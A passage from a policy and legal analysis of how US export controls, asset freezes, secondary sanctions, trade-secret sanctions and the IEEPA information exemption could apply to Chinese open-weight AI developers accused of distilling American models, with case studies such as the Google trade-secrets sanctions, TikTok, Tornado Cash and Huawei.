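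This closes the part of the gap that is most useful for training a large model, but other parts remain. A developer can still rent below the threshold, and might spread its work over several unconnected data centres. The rule's wording covers exports, reexports and transfers within foreign countries, so chips that an American cloud company installs in Virginia and never sends abroad appear to fall outside it. IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026) reported in June on a more modest proposal, the Cloud Security Act, which would allow American cloud companies to report suspected misuse to Commerce voluntarily.

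### The day after a listing

The table shows how these rules apply to an American company dealing with a newly listed Chinese developer. In this example, the entry covers all items subject to the regulations, has no footnote and comes without an asset freeze.

| May the company… | Answer | Rule | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| sell the developer chips? | Only with a licence | Advanced chips already needed one; the listing extends the requirement to ordinary chips | High |
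| rent it computing? | Depends on the place and amount | Chips abroad need a licence above the November 2026 threshold; smaller rentals, and chips that stay in the United States, appear to be outside it | Moderate, as the rule is new |
| send it a private bug fix? | Only with a licence | The fix is unpublished American software going to a listed party | High for finished code, lower for a fix awaiting publication |
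| publish a patch for everyone? | Yes | Published-information exclusion | High, except for some encryption software |
| download its open weights? | Yes | The developer receives nothing | High |
| pay for its online service? | Yes, with care over what users type | A payment is not an item, but unpublished code or technology in a question can be | High for the payment, moderate for the questions |
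| host its open model? | Yes | The weights are published, and hosting them sends the developer nothing | Fairly high; private technical support would need a licence |

An American engineer may post a bug fix on a public site, where the listed developer can pick it up, but needs a licence to email the same fix to the developer before publishing it. This is awkward for security flaws, because engineers normally warn the maker privately before disclosing them publicly. The exclusion for published material also covers some material submitted for publication, such as submissions to researchers doing work they intend to publish, but it is doubtful that a commercial lab fixing its product would qualify.

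A less obvious risk is sending source code to a listed company's online service. A user can send the service a question about a lease, which is not "technology" in the regulations' sense, but sending unpublished source code could violate the regulations. Programmers send coding models a great deal of source code, so if Moonshot were listed, a cautious American employer would tell its staff to stop using Moonshot's own service. The employer could still let them use K3 on its own machines, where the code never reaches Moonshot. Moonshot would lose customers, who would have a reason to switch to the downloaded weights.

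Hosts would have more work even where the law allows them to continue. Just Security expects "meaningful screening and diligence burdens" for cloud providers, model platforms and the intermediaries that connect customers to models. They would have to check that no private code or support reached the listed company. Separate rules restrict some work by Americans that supports certain military-intelligence users, even when it involves no shipment of items. A host would want legal advice on those rules if the government had accused the developer of helping Chinese intelligence.

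But the listing alone would not forbid a large American cloud company from signing Moonshot's commercial agreement for K3 and paying whatever it required, though an asset freeze would.

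## Asset freezes and secondary sanctions

An Entity List entry restricts what people may send to a developer. An asset freeze goes much further, barring Americans from paying the developer, releasing its money or signing a contract with it. It is also the obvious tool for Treasury Secretary Bessent, whose department administers the freezes.

### How a freeze works

Most American asset freezes rest on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 (IEEPA). It gives the president broad power over economic transactions, but only after the president declares a national emergency, as Casey explains in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (2024). The emergency must concern an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes largely from abroad. In practice, presidents decide for themselves what qualifies, and an emergency can last through several presidencies. The one President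 Carter declared over Iran in November 1979 was still in effect in June 2026, according to the Brennan Center's *Declared National Emergencies Under the National Emergencies Act* (2026).

The president then issues an executive order that describes the conduct the government may punish. Cravath's *A Deep Dive into US Sanctions and the Powers That Regulate Them* explains that the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) issues and enforces the detailed rules. Officials designate the people and companies that fit the order, and they don't need a court's approval first.

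Anyone in the United States who holds a designated company's property must freeze it. The company still owns the money in its New York bank account, but the bank may not pay it out or send it back. American customers may not pay the company, and American suppliers may not provide it with goods or services.

A freeze also covers any business that frozen companies together own at least half of, even if the business itself is not listed. Steptoe's *Weekly Sanctions Update* (2025) notes that OFAC adds their stakes together. If one frozen developer owns 30 per cent of a joint venture and another owns 25 per cent, the venture is frozen too. The rule does not extend to owners, so a fund that owns 60 per cent of a frozen developer is not frozen for that reason alone.

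General licences soften the effect. When the United States froze the assets of the Russian oil companies Rosneft and Lukoil in October 2025, it gave investors about a month to sell the companies' shares and debt, according to JD Supra's *OFAC Increases Sanctions on Rosneft and Lukoil* (2025). OFAC's *General License No. 128B* let drivers keep buying fuel at Lukoil stations outside Russia until late April 2026. The government can withdraw these permissions. Davis Polk (2026) reports that OFAC suspended five Iran licences indefinitely and gave companies until 8 September to finish business already under way, after which they needed individual permission.

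The maximum civil penalty for a sanctions violation is $377,700 or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater, according to the rules reproduced by CustomsMobile. An American cloud company that paid a frozen developer $50,000 could owe $377,700, and one that paid $1 million could owe $2 million. For a civil penalty, OFAC does not have to prove that the company meant to break the rules. For wilful violations, a court can fine the violator up to $1 million and imprison an individual for up to 20 years. The civil amounts did not rise in 2026 because a government shutdown left officials without the inflation figure they needed, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Inflation Adjustment for Federal Civil Monetary Penalties Nixed for 2026*.

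### The threat to foreign banks

A freeze blocks many payments between foreigners because dollar payments usually pass through an American bank. Suppose a Malaysian company pays a frozen Chinese developer in dollars. Its bank in Kuala Lumpur sends the payment through a correspondent account, which is an account it holds at a bank in New York. The New York bank must block the payment. If the companies switch to yuan, no American bank is involved and the freeze no longer blocks the payment.

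Secondary sanctions are meant to deter that kind of workaround. Under its Iran programme, the United States can bar American banks from keeping correspondent accounts for a foreign bank that does significant business with sanctioned Iranians. It can also freeze a foreign company's assets. In August 2026 it used an Iran-related order against the French company La Nivernaise de Raffinage. OFAC's *Iran General License AA* (2026) gave the company's business partners until 23 October to end their dealings with it.

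In December 2023, President Biden extended the threat of secondary sanctions to foreign banks that served Russia's military suppliers. According to LexBlog, the Treasury strengthened that threat in a later round and designated more than 300 people and companies.

Most banks comply with secondary sanctions because they earn far more from dollar business than from any sanctioned customer. Suppose a bank in Dubai earns $2 million a year from a sanctioned customer and $200 million a year from business that needs dollars. Keeping the customer is profitable only if the chance of losing the bank's American accounts is below 1 per cent a year, or lower still if the loss would last several years. But a small bank that earns only $1 million a year from dollar business would profit from keeping the same customer even if it were certain to lose those accounts, so sanctioned companies have an incentive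 to look for such a bank.

The effect on Russian payments is hard to measure because banks rarely disclose how many payments they refuse, and trade also rises and falls for other reasons. The Treasury's exceptions provide some indirect evidence. After freezing Rosneft, the Treasury issued a licence for dealings with two of the company's German subsidiaries, according to Steptoe. Most of a German refiner's customers and suppliers have no general duty to obey American sanctions, so the licence would have mattered much less if they and their banks had been willing to ignore the freeze.

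Companies often restrict more than the law requires, which is known as over-compliance. *Internet Sanctions on Russian Media* (2024) notes that exceptions meant to protect ordinary people sometimes fail because companies refuse the permitted dealings too. Companies also regularly keep their restrictions after a government lifts sanctions. An American threat of sanctions can therefore have effects well beyond its legal reach, including some the government did not want.

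### The Google trade-secrets case

On 19 October 2026 the United States froze the assets of five Chinese companies under the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act. The case began with Linwei Ding, a Google engineer. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Over Google Trade-Secret Theft* (2026), the Justice Department alleged that Ding had uploaded more than 2,000 pages of company material about chips and systems for AI computing.

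Ding founded Shanghai Zhisuan Technology in 2023. IANS's *US sanctions five Chinese firms over AI theft* (2026) reports that he then applied to MiraclePlus, a Beijing venture capital firm with a startup programme, and promised to replicate Google's infrastructure for use in China. MiraclePlus provided seed money in return for a stake.

In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August the judge threw out the espionage counts for lack of evidence that Ding had meant to benefit the Chinese government. The theft convictions stood. ABC News reported that the judge sentenced Ding to 12 months in prison and that the Justice Department was appealing the dismissal of the espionage counts.

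The State Department sanctioned Zhisuan for engaging in or benefiting from the theft, and MiraclePlus for supporting it financially. It also sanctioned two MiraclePlus funds, and a company that one of them wholly owns, because of their ties to MiraclePlus. EconoTimes points out that the sanctions do not establish that MiraclePlus itself took anything from Google.

The U.S. Congress' *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022* (2023) lists twelve penalties, including a freeze, an Entity List entry and visa bans for company officers. Once the president has identified a company in a report to Congress, the president must impose at least five of them or issue a waiver. OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026) shows the five that the government chose:

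- a freeze on all property within American reach, and a ban on all transactions except the import of goods;
- a ban on loans from American financial institutions totalling more than $10 million in a year;
- a ban on foreign-exchange transactions under US jurisdiction;
- a ban on bank transfers under US jurisdiction;
- a ban on Americans buying significant amounts of the company's shares or debt.

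All five companies received the same penalties. The asset freeze already covers most of what the other four penalties forbid, so those four seem to serve mainly to reach the legal minimum.

OFAC issued two general licences with the sanctions. The first, judging by its title, permits whatever the Treasury's existing cyber-sanctions rules already allow. The second gives people until 19 January 2027 to wind down their dealings with MiraclePlus, its three related companies and certain businesses they own. This wind-down period does not cover dealings with Zhisuan.

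The government first used the act more than three years after it took effect. On 24 February 2026, the State Department sanctioned a Russian company known as Operation Zero, its owner and an affiliate in the United Arab Emirates for dealing in trade secrets stolen from an American company, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026). The act expires in January 2030.

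AI investors may find the treatment of MiraclePlus more worrying than that of Zhisuan. The act's clause on people who steal or benefit from secrets applies only if they did so "knowingly", which includes cases where they should have known. The clause on people who provide significant support for a theft does not contain that word. A fund considering an investment in a lab accused of distillation now has good reason to ask where the lab got its training data.

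### Why distillation fits the act poorly

The act covers only trade secrets, as defined in federal criminal law. Roughly, information is a trade secret if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret and it is valuable because others do not know it. Google's internal documents easily meet this definition, since Google never meant its customers to see them.

A lab that distils an American company's model collects answers that the company sells to its customers. Maldonado (2026) states in *The United States Needs a Strategic Response to Adversarial AI Distillation* that such answers are not trade secrets. She also expects companies to struggle to prove that the copied answers gave the new model its abilities.

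By contrast, the research group IAPS recommends in *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) that the government consider using the act against DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. It argues that a model's capabilities may count as a trade secret when a lab extracts them in bulk, but concedes that this would be a novel reading.

The scale of the copying makes that reading more plausible. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026), Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A single answer is hardly a secret, but millions of well-chosen ones could reveal how a model reasons. The false accounts also support that reading, because federal law treats misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret. However, the same law allows reverse engineering, which closely resembles studying a product's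 output to learn how it works.

In a follow-up memo with the same main title, IAPS proposed that Congress settle the matter by amending H.R. 8283, the bill on model theft, so that the companies it identifies count as having taken part in activity connected to trade-secret theft. That would make sanctions under the act easier to justify, but it would also extend the bill's very broad definition of an attack to the act, which has heavier penalties.

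The procedure would also be harder to defend in a distillation case. Morgan Lewis' *Are US Intellectual Property-Based Sanctions Imminent* (2024) asked whether the government would need a court finding of theft before it could act. The October sanctions did not settle this question, because a jury had already convicted Ding. Law360's *Parties Will Face Barriers Challenging Trade Secret Sanctions* (2023) notes that the act itself gives a company no way to argue that the information was not secret or that the company had a right to use it. Moonshot and Anthropic would disagree on both points, and no jury has considered them.

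The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not require a trade secret, so the president can use it without resolving whether one is involved. According to Just Security, an existing order on cyber sanctions might already cover distillation, but a new emergency order written for that purpose would be better.

### A freeze on an open-weight developer

Suppose the president issued such an order and OFAC froze the assets of a Chinese developer with a business like Moonshot's. Suppose also that the order exposed foreigners who kept dealing with the developer to secondary sanctions.

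American banks would have to freeze any of the developer's money that reached them. A Chinese bank with a large dollar business would have good reason to close the developer's account, unless Beijing used its laws to stop the bank from complying. A local bank that worked only in yuan could take over the developer's payroll and rent payments. The developer would have trouble paying foreign suppliers, but it could keep operating in China.

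American investors could not put in more money or sell their shares without permission. The Treasury might give them a month to sell, as it did with Rosneft and Lukoil, but they would probably get a poor price because they would all be selling at once. Chinese investors could stay, but any that also manage American money would have to consider the example of MiraclePlus.

A cloud company in Singapore that sells access to the model and pays the developer a share of the revenue would face a harder choice. If it pays in US dollars, a bank in New York will probably stop the payment. If it pays in Singapore dollars, it may not break American law, but it still risks being sanctioned itself. Such a company probably depends on American chips, banks and customers, so it would likely stop selling the model to keep them.

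If the same company instead hosts an older model whose licence requires no payment or agreement, it sends the developer nothing and has no contract to cancel. Officials could still argue that hosting supports the developer by bringing it users and prestige. That is harder to prove than a bank transfer, but cautious hosts might drop the model anyway.

A student in Jakarta who downloads the weights and runs them at a university has no account with the developer and pays it nothing, so no bank sees a transaction and the Treasury does not know who the student is. Secondary sanctions, which are such a strong threat against a bank, have almost nothing to target here. For an American student, it is also unclear whether sanctions law can forbid a free download at all, because Congress has limited how far sanctions can restrict information.

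The effect of a freeze on the developer's decision to publish its next model is hard to predict. A freeze would cut off fees from foreign hosts, which are one commercial reason to release weights. But a developer that could no longer sell abroad might publish anyway, because free downloads would be its best remaining way to win foreign users. I expect the loss of fees to outweigh this incentive only for a developer that earned a lot from foreign hosts.

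### Escalating in phases

Just Security's March 2026 article proposes building up to a freeze in three phases. First, Commerce would put DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax on the Entity List. If that failed, the president would declare an emergency over the theft of American AI capabilities and bar American cloud companies from renting the three labs computing power for training. The government would also freeze the assets of executives, researchers and engineers directly involved in the copying, and of the middlemen who ran the false accounts.

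In the last phase, the government would fully freeze the labs' assets and threaten secondary sanctions against foreign cloud companies and chip smugglers that kept helping the labs. At every phase, it would tell the labs how to get relief, for example by ending their campaigns and dismantling the networks of false accounts in a way that outsiders could verify.

The article argues that freezing the labs' assets at once would invite retaliation and use up the government's leverage. The middle phase is the most useful part of the plan because it would penalise the people who did the copying without cutting off everyone who deals with the labs. The ban on renting chips would also cover those inside the United States, which November's export rule appears to leave out.

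The plan has not moved past its first phase. In *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, Zhou (2026) wrote in mid-October that the government had put no developer on the Entity List over distillation. In August, two Republican and two Democratic senators introduced the *Blocking Large-scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026). The president can carry out the plan without a new law, but the delay in listing DeepSeek has already made the plan's threats less credible.

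The article recommends tying each penalty to documented conduct and preparing for Chinese retaliation through rare earth supplies, to limit the risk it poses. That is sensible, but preparing would mean finding other suppliers, which takes years.

A freeze would also hurt American companies. Just Security warns that it would disrupt payments, hosting and licensing, and would raise hard questions for companies that have built products on Chinese open-weight models. Nearly 200 Silicon Valley companies signed a joint statement in July against banning Chinese open models, according to Caixin's *美财政部威胁制裁中国模型 硅谷200家企业联名反对* (2026). A freeze is narrower than a ban, but companies that over-comply might treat it as one.

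Critics also accuse the American labs of hypocrisy because they trained their own models on web material, often without permission. Just Security replies that copyright owners can sue those labs in American courts, and that the government has its own interest in keeping American capabilities away from China's military. This is a fair answer to an American audience, but it may be less convincing to foreign governments whose own writers and artists have the same complaint. The plan needs those governments' help against middlemen abroad.

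Maldonado doubts that sanctions would deter labs with state backing, which might accept the losses and carry on. The effect depends largely on how much a lab wants foreign customers and investors. The plan also relies on the promise of relief, which over-compliance weakens. If banks and hosts still avoid a lab after the government lifts its sanctions, the lab gains less by changing its behaviour.

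Like H.R. 8283, the plan would leave the labs free to publish their weights. Just Security cites an analysis that found other Chinese labs pick up the extracted capabilities from published techniques and open-weight releases, a route that sanctions on particular companies cannot easily block.

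## Whether sanctions law can reach a free download

If the Treasury froze Moonshot's assets, an American who downloaded K3 for free would probably break no law. IEEPA, the emergency-powers law behind most freezes, protects the import of information, and Moonshot may have no property interest in a copy on someone else's computer. But no court has ruled on model weights, so these conclusions depend on cases about videos, films and cryptocurrency software.

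The question became practical in the summer of 2026. Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban Chinese AI Models* lists an emergency declaration under IEEPA among the measures proposed that summer. The declaration would have restricted commercial transactions in Chinese models themselves, regardless of each developer's conduct.

### Are weights information?

In the 1980s, American officials seized shipments of books and magazines from embargoed countries, and the Treasury restricted how Americans could pay for such material from Cuba. Congress responded with an exemption in 1988 and broadened it in 1994. The appeals court in *Kalantari v. NITV, Inc* (2003) calls this exemption the Berman Amendment.

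The current text, in the U.S. Code's *Presidential authorities*, gives the president no power to "regulate or prohibit, directly or indirectly" the import or export of "any information or informational materials". The exemption covers both commercial and free dealings, "regardless of format or medium of transmission". Its examples include publications, films, posters, phonograph records, CD-ROMs and news wire feeds.

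The exclusions from this exemption apply only to exports. They cover material that the government controls under two sections of an older export law, and material covered by the espionage laws. An American who downloads weights from a server in Beijing is importing them, so the exclusions don't apply. They could apply when Hugging Face sends K3 to a user in Brazil, but Congress repealed the two sections in 2018, and it is unclear what remains of the exclusions.

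The argument for protecting weights is that they are numbers, numbers are information, and Congress protected "any" information. Congress also named CD-ROMs, which in 1994 often held software. *Notes Common to the "Information or Informational Materials" Definitional Provision*, a commentary on the Treasury's rules, reads the 1994 text as placing no limit on the types of items that qualify.

The argument against is that courts often interpret a general term by looking at the examples around it, and everything on the list carries something for a person to read, watch or hear. People run K3's parameters much as they would run a machine, rather than reading them, and the output may be working attack code. A phonograph record also needs a machine, but it plays back what musicians performed, while a model produces new text.

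The wording favours the downloader. To rule the other way, a court would have to read "any information" as "any information that people consume directly", which Congress could easily have written. But judges might find the narrower reading attractive because the file might help someone attack a hospital.

A pending case raises this issue. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that on 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, arguing among other things that a model is informational material. Commerce was relying on export-control law, which has no exemption for such material, so the judge could decide the case without ruling on whether a model is informational material.

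### What the TikTok rulings protect

In August 2020, President Trump used emergency powers against TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app. The Commerce Department then drew up five prohibitions that would have removed TikTok from American app stores, cut off its hosting and network services, and stopped other software from using its code. Two federal courts blocked the prohibitions for different reasons.

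In a case brought by TikTok users, a court in Pennsylvania considered that the prohibitions indirectly regulated informational materials, because they would have stopped more than 100 million Americans from sharing videos and other material through the app. The court took this view even though the rules mentioned only business transactions.

In *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020), the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia looked at the government's purpose instead. It read the law as forbidding the government to regulate information indirectly, but allowing it to burden information incidentally while pursuing something else. The court identified the purpose from the documents the government had relied on when it made its decision. The stated goals were to keep American users' data from China and to keep Chinese propaganda out of the United States, both of which concerned information.

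The court illustrated the difference with a hypothetical about the New York Times. The government might lawfully shut down the newspaper for smuggling drugs with its deliveries, even though readers would lose their news. But it could not use emergency powers to stop the news itself, even indirectly, by forbidding banks and ink suppliers to deal with the paper.

On this reasoning, whether a measure against Moonshot was lawful would depend on why the government adopted it. If the government cited fraud and theft in its documents and froze the company's money, any effect on downloads would probably be incidental. If it instead wrote that K3 was too dangerous to circulate, the weights would be the target. Emergency powers are therefore weakest when the government's aim is to limit a model's worldwide spread.

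Officials could not easily solve this with careful drafting. In the TikTok case, the government pointed to a passage near the end of Commerce's memorandum that described the aim more narrowly. The court read the whole memorandum and did not accept the narrower description.

The government also could not avoid the exemption by calling distillation espionage. A 2014 addition to IEEPA lets the president block the property of those who commit economic espionage in cyberspace, but the court held that the addition created no exception to the protection for information.

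The rulings have limits as precedents. The government did not dispute that TikTok videos were informational materials, so neither court had to decide whether software qualifies. Both rulings were also preliminary. The government appealed, according to Hogan Lovells' *Court rulings reinforce limitations on sweeping executive orders based on IEEPA*, but the Biden administration withdrew the TikTok order in 2021 before the appeals courts had decided. The facts also favored TikTok. In *Court Again Enjoins Anti-TikTok Executive Order*, Goldman considers the campaign against TikTok and WeChat so tainted by xenophobia and censorship that the details of the legal reasoning hardly matter. If he is right, the government might do better with a well-documented case about fraudulent accounts.

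### Paying for existing weights

The exemption may protect some payments as well as free downloads. This matters because K3's licence requires larger hosts to enter an agreement that a freeze would normally forbid.

But the D.C. court cited *Walsh v. Brady*, a 1991 case about a businessman who wanted to travel to Cuba to buy political posters. He lost because the travel restrictions were meant to deprive Cuba of hard currency and were only loosely connected with importing posters. As an example of an unlawful rule, the *Walsh* judges described one that let Americans import the posters but made them pay into a blocked account in the seller's name. A freeze similarly diverts a developer's licence fees into a blocked account.

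*Kalantari*, a dispute over American rights to Iranian films, also supports the host's position. The court read the exemption as protecting transactions that accompany the import of such material. If weights count as information, a host could argue that paying Moonshot for the right to use K3 is like paying an Iranian studio for the right to show a film.

The Treasury takes a narrower view. Its Iran rules do not protect material that is "not fully created and in existence" when the parties make the deal, or services such as marketing or help with creating the material. The D.C. court thought this went too far, because a rule about marketing could be a disguised attempt to control the information being marketed. But it accepted that many such rules are lawful.

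The table applies these arguments to a Moonshot under an asset freeze adopted to punish theft.

| An American wants to… | For allowing it | For forbidding it | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| download K3 free | The file already exists, and Moonshot receives nothing | Weights are a tool and not information | Lawful |
| pay Moonshot for the right to host K3 | The exemption covers commercial imports, and blocking the fee would undermine it | This is a business contract with a frozen company | Uncertain |
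| subscribe to Moonshot's own online service | The answers are text | Moonshot performs a service, and the answers do not exist when the customer pays | Forbidden |
| pay Moonshot to train a custom model | The finished weights would be information | They do not exist yet | Forbidden |

Few large hosts would want to test the second row when they could ask the Treasury for a licence instead.

### Does the developer still own the file?

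IEEPA lets the president block property in which a foreigner has "any interest". If Moonshot has no interest in the copy of K3 on a laptop in Ohio, a freeze does not cover that copy, whether or not weights count as information. The closest case concerns Tornado Cash, a program that hides where cryptocurrency came from.

Willett (2024), in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*, explains how Tornado Cash worked. A user sent, say, 100 units of the cryptocurrency ether to a shared pool and received a secret key. Anyone with the key could later withdraw 100 units to a different address. Outsiders could easily match the deposit to the withdrawal if only one person used the pool, but not if thousands did.

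The pools ran on "smart contracts", programs stored on a public blockchain that carry out transactions automatically. The developers could change them at first, but gave up that power in 2020 in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants. After that, nobody could alter, remove or control at least 20 of the programs, including the pools.

North Korea's Lazarus hacking group used Tornado Cash's pools to launder stolen cryptocurrency. In August 2022 OFAC put the Tornado Cash website and 37 smart contracts on its sanctions list. Three months later it replaced that designation with one covering 53 blockchain addresses. Americans could no longer use the pools without permission, though OFAC said they could still interact with the open-source code in other ways.

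Six Tornado Cash users sued, including one who had used it to donate to Ukraine's war effort without exposing himself to Russian hackers. They lost in the trial court but won on appeal in November 2024, when three judges of the Fifth Circuit held that the unchangeable programs were not property.

Judge Willett reasoned that property must be something that can be owned, that ownership normally includes the right to exclude others, and that nobody could exclude anyone from these programs. OFAC's own definition of property includes contracts and services, but the court held that the programs were neither. A contract needs two parties, and one side here was only software. A service involves human effort, and the programs were tools. The court distinguished them from programs that somebody could still change or disconnect, which can be owned.

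The court also observed that the software kept running despite the sanctions, and that North Korean hackers could still withdraw their money. It suggested that Congress might update the 1977 law, but said that judges could not.

Published weights resemble the unchangeable programs in that Moonshot has, in practice, lost the power to exclude people from downloaded copies.

But people can lose practical control of something and still own it. A novelist cannot take back the copies in readers' homes but still owns the copyright. OFAC's definition of property includes copyrights and patents, and Willett accepted that people can own both. Moonshot also kept contractual rights when it attached conditions to K3's commercial use. The Tornado Cash developers had permanently given up their control, and the court found no evidence that the programs brought Tornado Cash itself any fees.

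Moonshot may not have a copyright in K3's weights. American copyright requires a human author, but a training process sets the weights. Moonshot could argue that its engineers made creative choices about the data and the design. If a court rejected that argument, Moonshot would have to rely mainly on its contracts with people who accepted the licence.

The developer's interest is weaker under a permissive licence, which lets anyone use, change and sell the model without paying. DeepSeek released its R1 model on such terms. It may still have a copyright, but it has already given everyone permission to do nearly everything the copyright covers, and it has no fee to collect. The Treasury could say that "any interest" includes what remains, but a judge might well question whether there is anything left to freeze.

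Running a downloaded model is further from an ordinary sanctions violation than using Tornado Cash was. Money that users put into Tornado Cash mixed with North Korea's and made North Korea's harder to trace, whereas K3 runs on the user's own computer and nothing reaches Moonshot. This is a better defence than the ownership argument because it doesn't depend on who owns the weights, and the Fifth Circuit's view of ownership binds federal trial courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi.

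Some sanctions, including those in the Google trade-secrets case, have an exception for importing goods, but it would be a poor basis for downloading model weights. Later sanctions bills borrow their definition of a "good" from the Export Administration Act of 1979. That definition covered articles, materials and manufactured products but excluded technical data, and the Act classed computer software as technology. Model weights are therefore probably not goods, although the hard drive that stores them is. The House bill on model theft, H.R. 8283, refers to the 1979 definition, but the text the House published in April 2026 has no exception for importing goods.

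### Is sharing weights speech?

The First Amendment matters most if a court decides that model weights fall outside IEEPA's exemption. The exemption and the First Amendment are related because Congress meant the exemption partly to keep embargoes from restricting information that the First Amendment protects (ASIL, 2021).

Moonshot would have little basis for a First Amendment challenge, because the Supreme Court held in 2020 that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights. Americans who download or republish weights do have those rights, which include receiving material from abroad. In 1965 the Court struck down a law that required the post office to hold communist propaganda from overseas until the recipient asked for it in writing.

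Vagle (2026) acknowledges in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that it is unclear whether weights are speech. Analysis usually starts with two cases about encryption software, which the United States once controlled as a weapon.

In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit ruled that the government could not require Daniel Bernstein to get a licence before publishing an encryption program he had written as a graduate student. The panel reasoned that cryptographers use source code, the version of a program that people write and read, to explain ideas to one another. In *Banning What Beats Us*, an opinion newsletter, polispandit (2026) calls this the closest precedent for controlling K3 and says the government backed down. The government did relax its rules, but the Ninth Circuit had also withdrawn the panel's ruling so that more judges could rehear the case, and they never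 decided it.

*Junger v. Daley* is the safer precedent. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, even though it makes a computer do something. But the court said judges should consider the code's function when deciding how much regulation to allow. The government could regulate what the code does if the regulation served an important interest and did not restrict much more speech than necessary.

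Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code because no person writes them and hardly anyone can read them. They are more like object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, and the Bernstein panel did not decide whether object code is protected. Supporters of protection can answer that researchers study weights directly, alter them and publish the results for colleagues to check, so sharing the file is part of their scientific exchange. This argument is convincing for a laboratory that studies how models work, but less so for a company that wants a cheaper customer-service assistant.

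The WeChat case suggests another approach, which does not depend on weights counting as speech. In September 2020 a federal judge in San Francisco stopped the Commerce Department from banning WeChat, a Chinese messaging app, after American users sued. Many of them had no other practical way to talk to family in China. The judge found that the ban raised serious First Amendment questions and pointed to narrower measures, such as keeping the app off government devices.

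Americans who use K3 to write or to run a news site could make a similar argument, but most of them could switch to another model, while WeChat's users had no real substitute. A researcher who needed K3 in particular, for instance to check it for a backdoor, would have a better case.

The First Amendment would therefore make a ban on downloads slower to adopt and easier to challenge, but would not necessarily defeat it. The government would need evidence about what the particular model can do and would have to explain why a narrower rule would not be enough. Vagle recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system for weights without waiting for courts to decide whether weights are speech. That seems prudent, since a system without them could be struck down in the first lawsuit.

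### Powers with fewer limits

The Commerce Department can restrict foreign information technology that threatens American security, and it used this power in 2024 to ban the Russian antivirus maker Kaspersky. According to The Decoder's *Trump administration reportedly builds a slow-motion ban on Chinese AI models*, Commerce reportedly drafted rules as early as the summer of 2025 to protect domestic supply chains from Chinese open-source models.

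This power comes from a 2019 executive order based on IEEPA, so IEEPA's exemption still applies. The TikTok ban relied on the same order. The power suits the problem better than an asset freeze in one respect, because the order was designed to target imports, as the Harvard Law Review essay notes. Commerce could defend a narrow rule more easily than a general ban. For example, a rule that kept Chinese models out of power stations' control systems would have grid safety as its stated purpose, and everybody else could still download the models.

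The exemption does not apply to export-control law, but that law governs what leaves the country, and its current rules mostly exclude published software. It works far better against a closed model, because the developer still controls it. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) reports that after Commerce sent Anthropic an order in a single letter in June, the company disabled both models for all its customers worldwide because it could not check each user's nationality in real time.

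A new statute could give the government the broadest authority. Congress could narrow the exemption or ban a product, as it did in 2024 when it required TikTok's owner to sell the app or lose access to the American market. The First Amendment would still apply, although the Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law. H.R. 8283 would leave the exemption in place because its asset freezes would use IEEPA's powers.

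A law against downloading Chinese weights would face strong opposition, including from some American competitors of Chinese developers. Just Security reports that OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and Amazon later joined the AI companies that had signed July's letter against restrictions. Congress would also have to define what it was banning. The Atlantic Council asks how a ban would treat an American company running a Chinese model on its own servers, a version improved by an American startup, or a derived model later hosted in Europe. If the law covered only the original file, a user could get around it by training the model a little further. If it covered every model derived from that file, American companies would need to know the origins of every model they used, and Congress would have to decide how much further training makes a model a new one.

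## Cutting off supplies: Huawei, SenseTime and Zhipu

American law can deny a developer chips, software and services for its next model, even if it cannot stop people from downloading one already published. The United States has cut off supplies in this way to several Chinese technology companies. Huawei, which makes phones and network equipment, is one of the most informative cases. The record for Chinese AI developers is shorter, and it is harder to interpret because all of them face limits on American chips whether or not Commerce has listed them.

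### Huawei's two stages

The US Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. Within days it issued a temporary general licence, which let American companies keep supporting Huawei's existing phones and networks. It extended the licence several times, until August 2020. Many foreign manufacturers could also keep supplying Huawei, because their goods fell outside American export controls. The most important was TSMC, the Taiwanese company that made the processors Huawei designed for its phones.

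The damaging rules came a year later. In May 2020 Commerce applied a version of the foreign direct product rule to chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs with American equipment. Huawei could still buy chips designed by other companies, so Commerce extended the rule to those in August. TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei in September.

| Year | Huawei's revenue (billion yuan) | Phones shipped (million) |
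|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 721.2 | 206 |
| 2019 | 858.8 | 240.6 |
| 2020 | 891.4 | 188.5 |
| 2021 | 636.8 | under 36 |
| 2022 | 642.3 | – |
| 2023 | 704.2 | – |
| 2024 | 862.1 | – |
| 2025 | 880.9 | 46.7 (China only) |

The first stage did Huawei little visible harm. Its revenue grew by 19 per cent in 2019, and its phone shipments rose by 17 per cent from the 2018 total given in PhoneArena's *As Apple & Samsung declined, Huawei's smartphone shipments exploded in 2018*. These figures probably understate the effect, since Huawei had stockpiled parts and strong sales in China made up for the customers it was losing in Europe.

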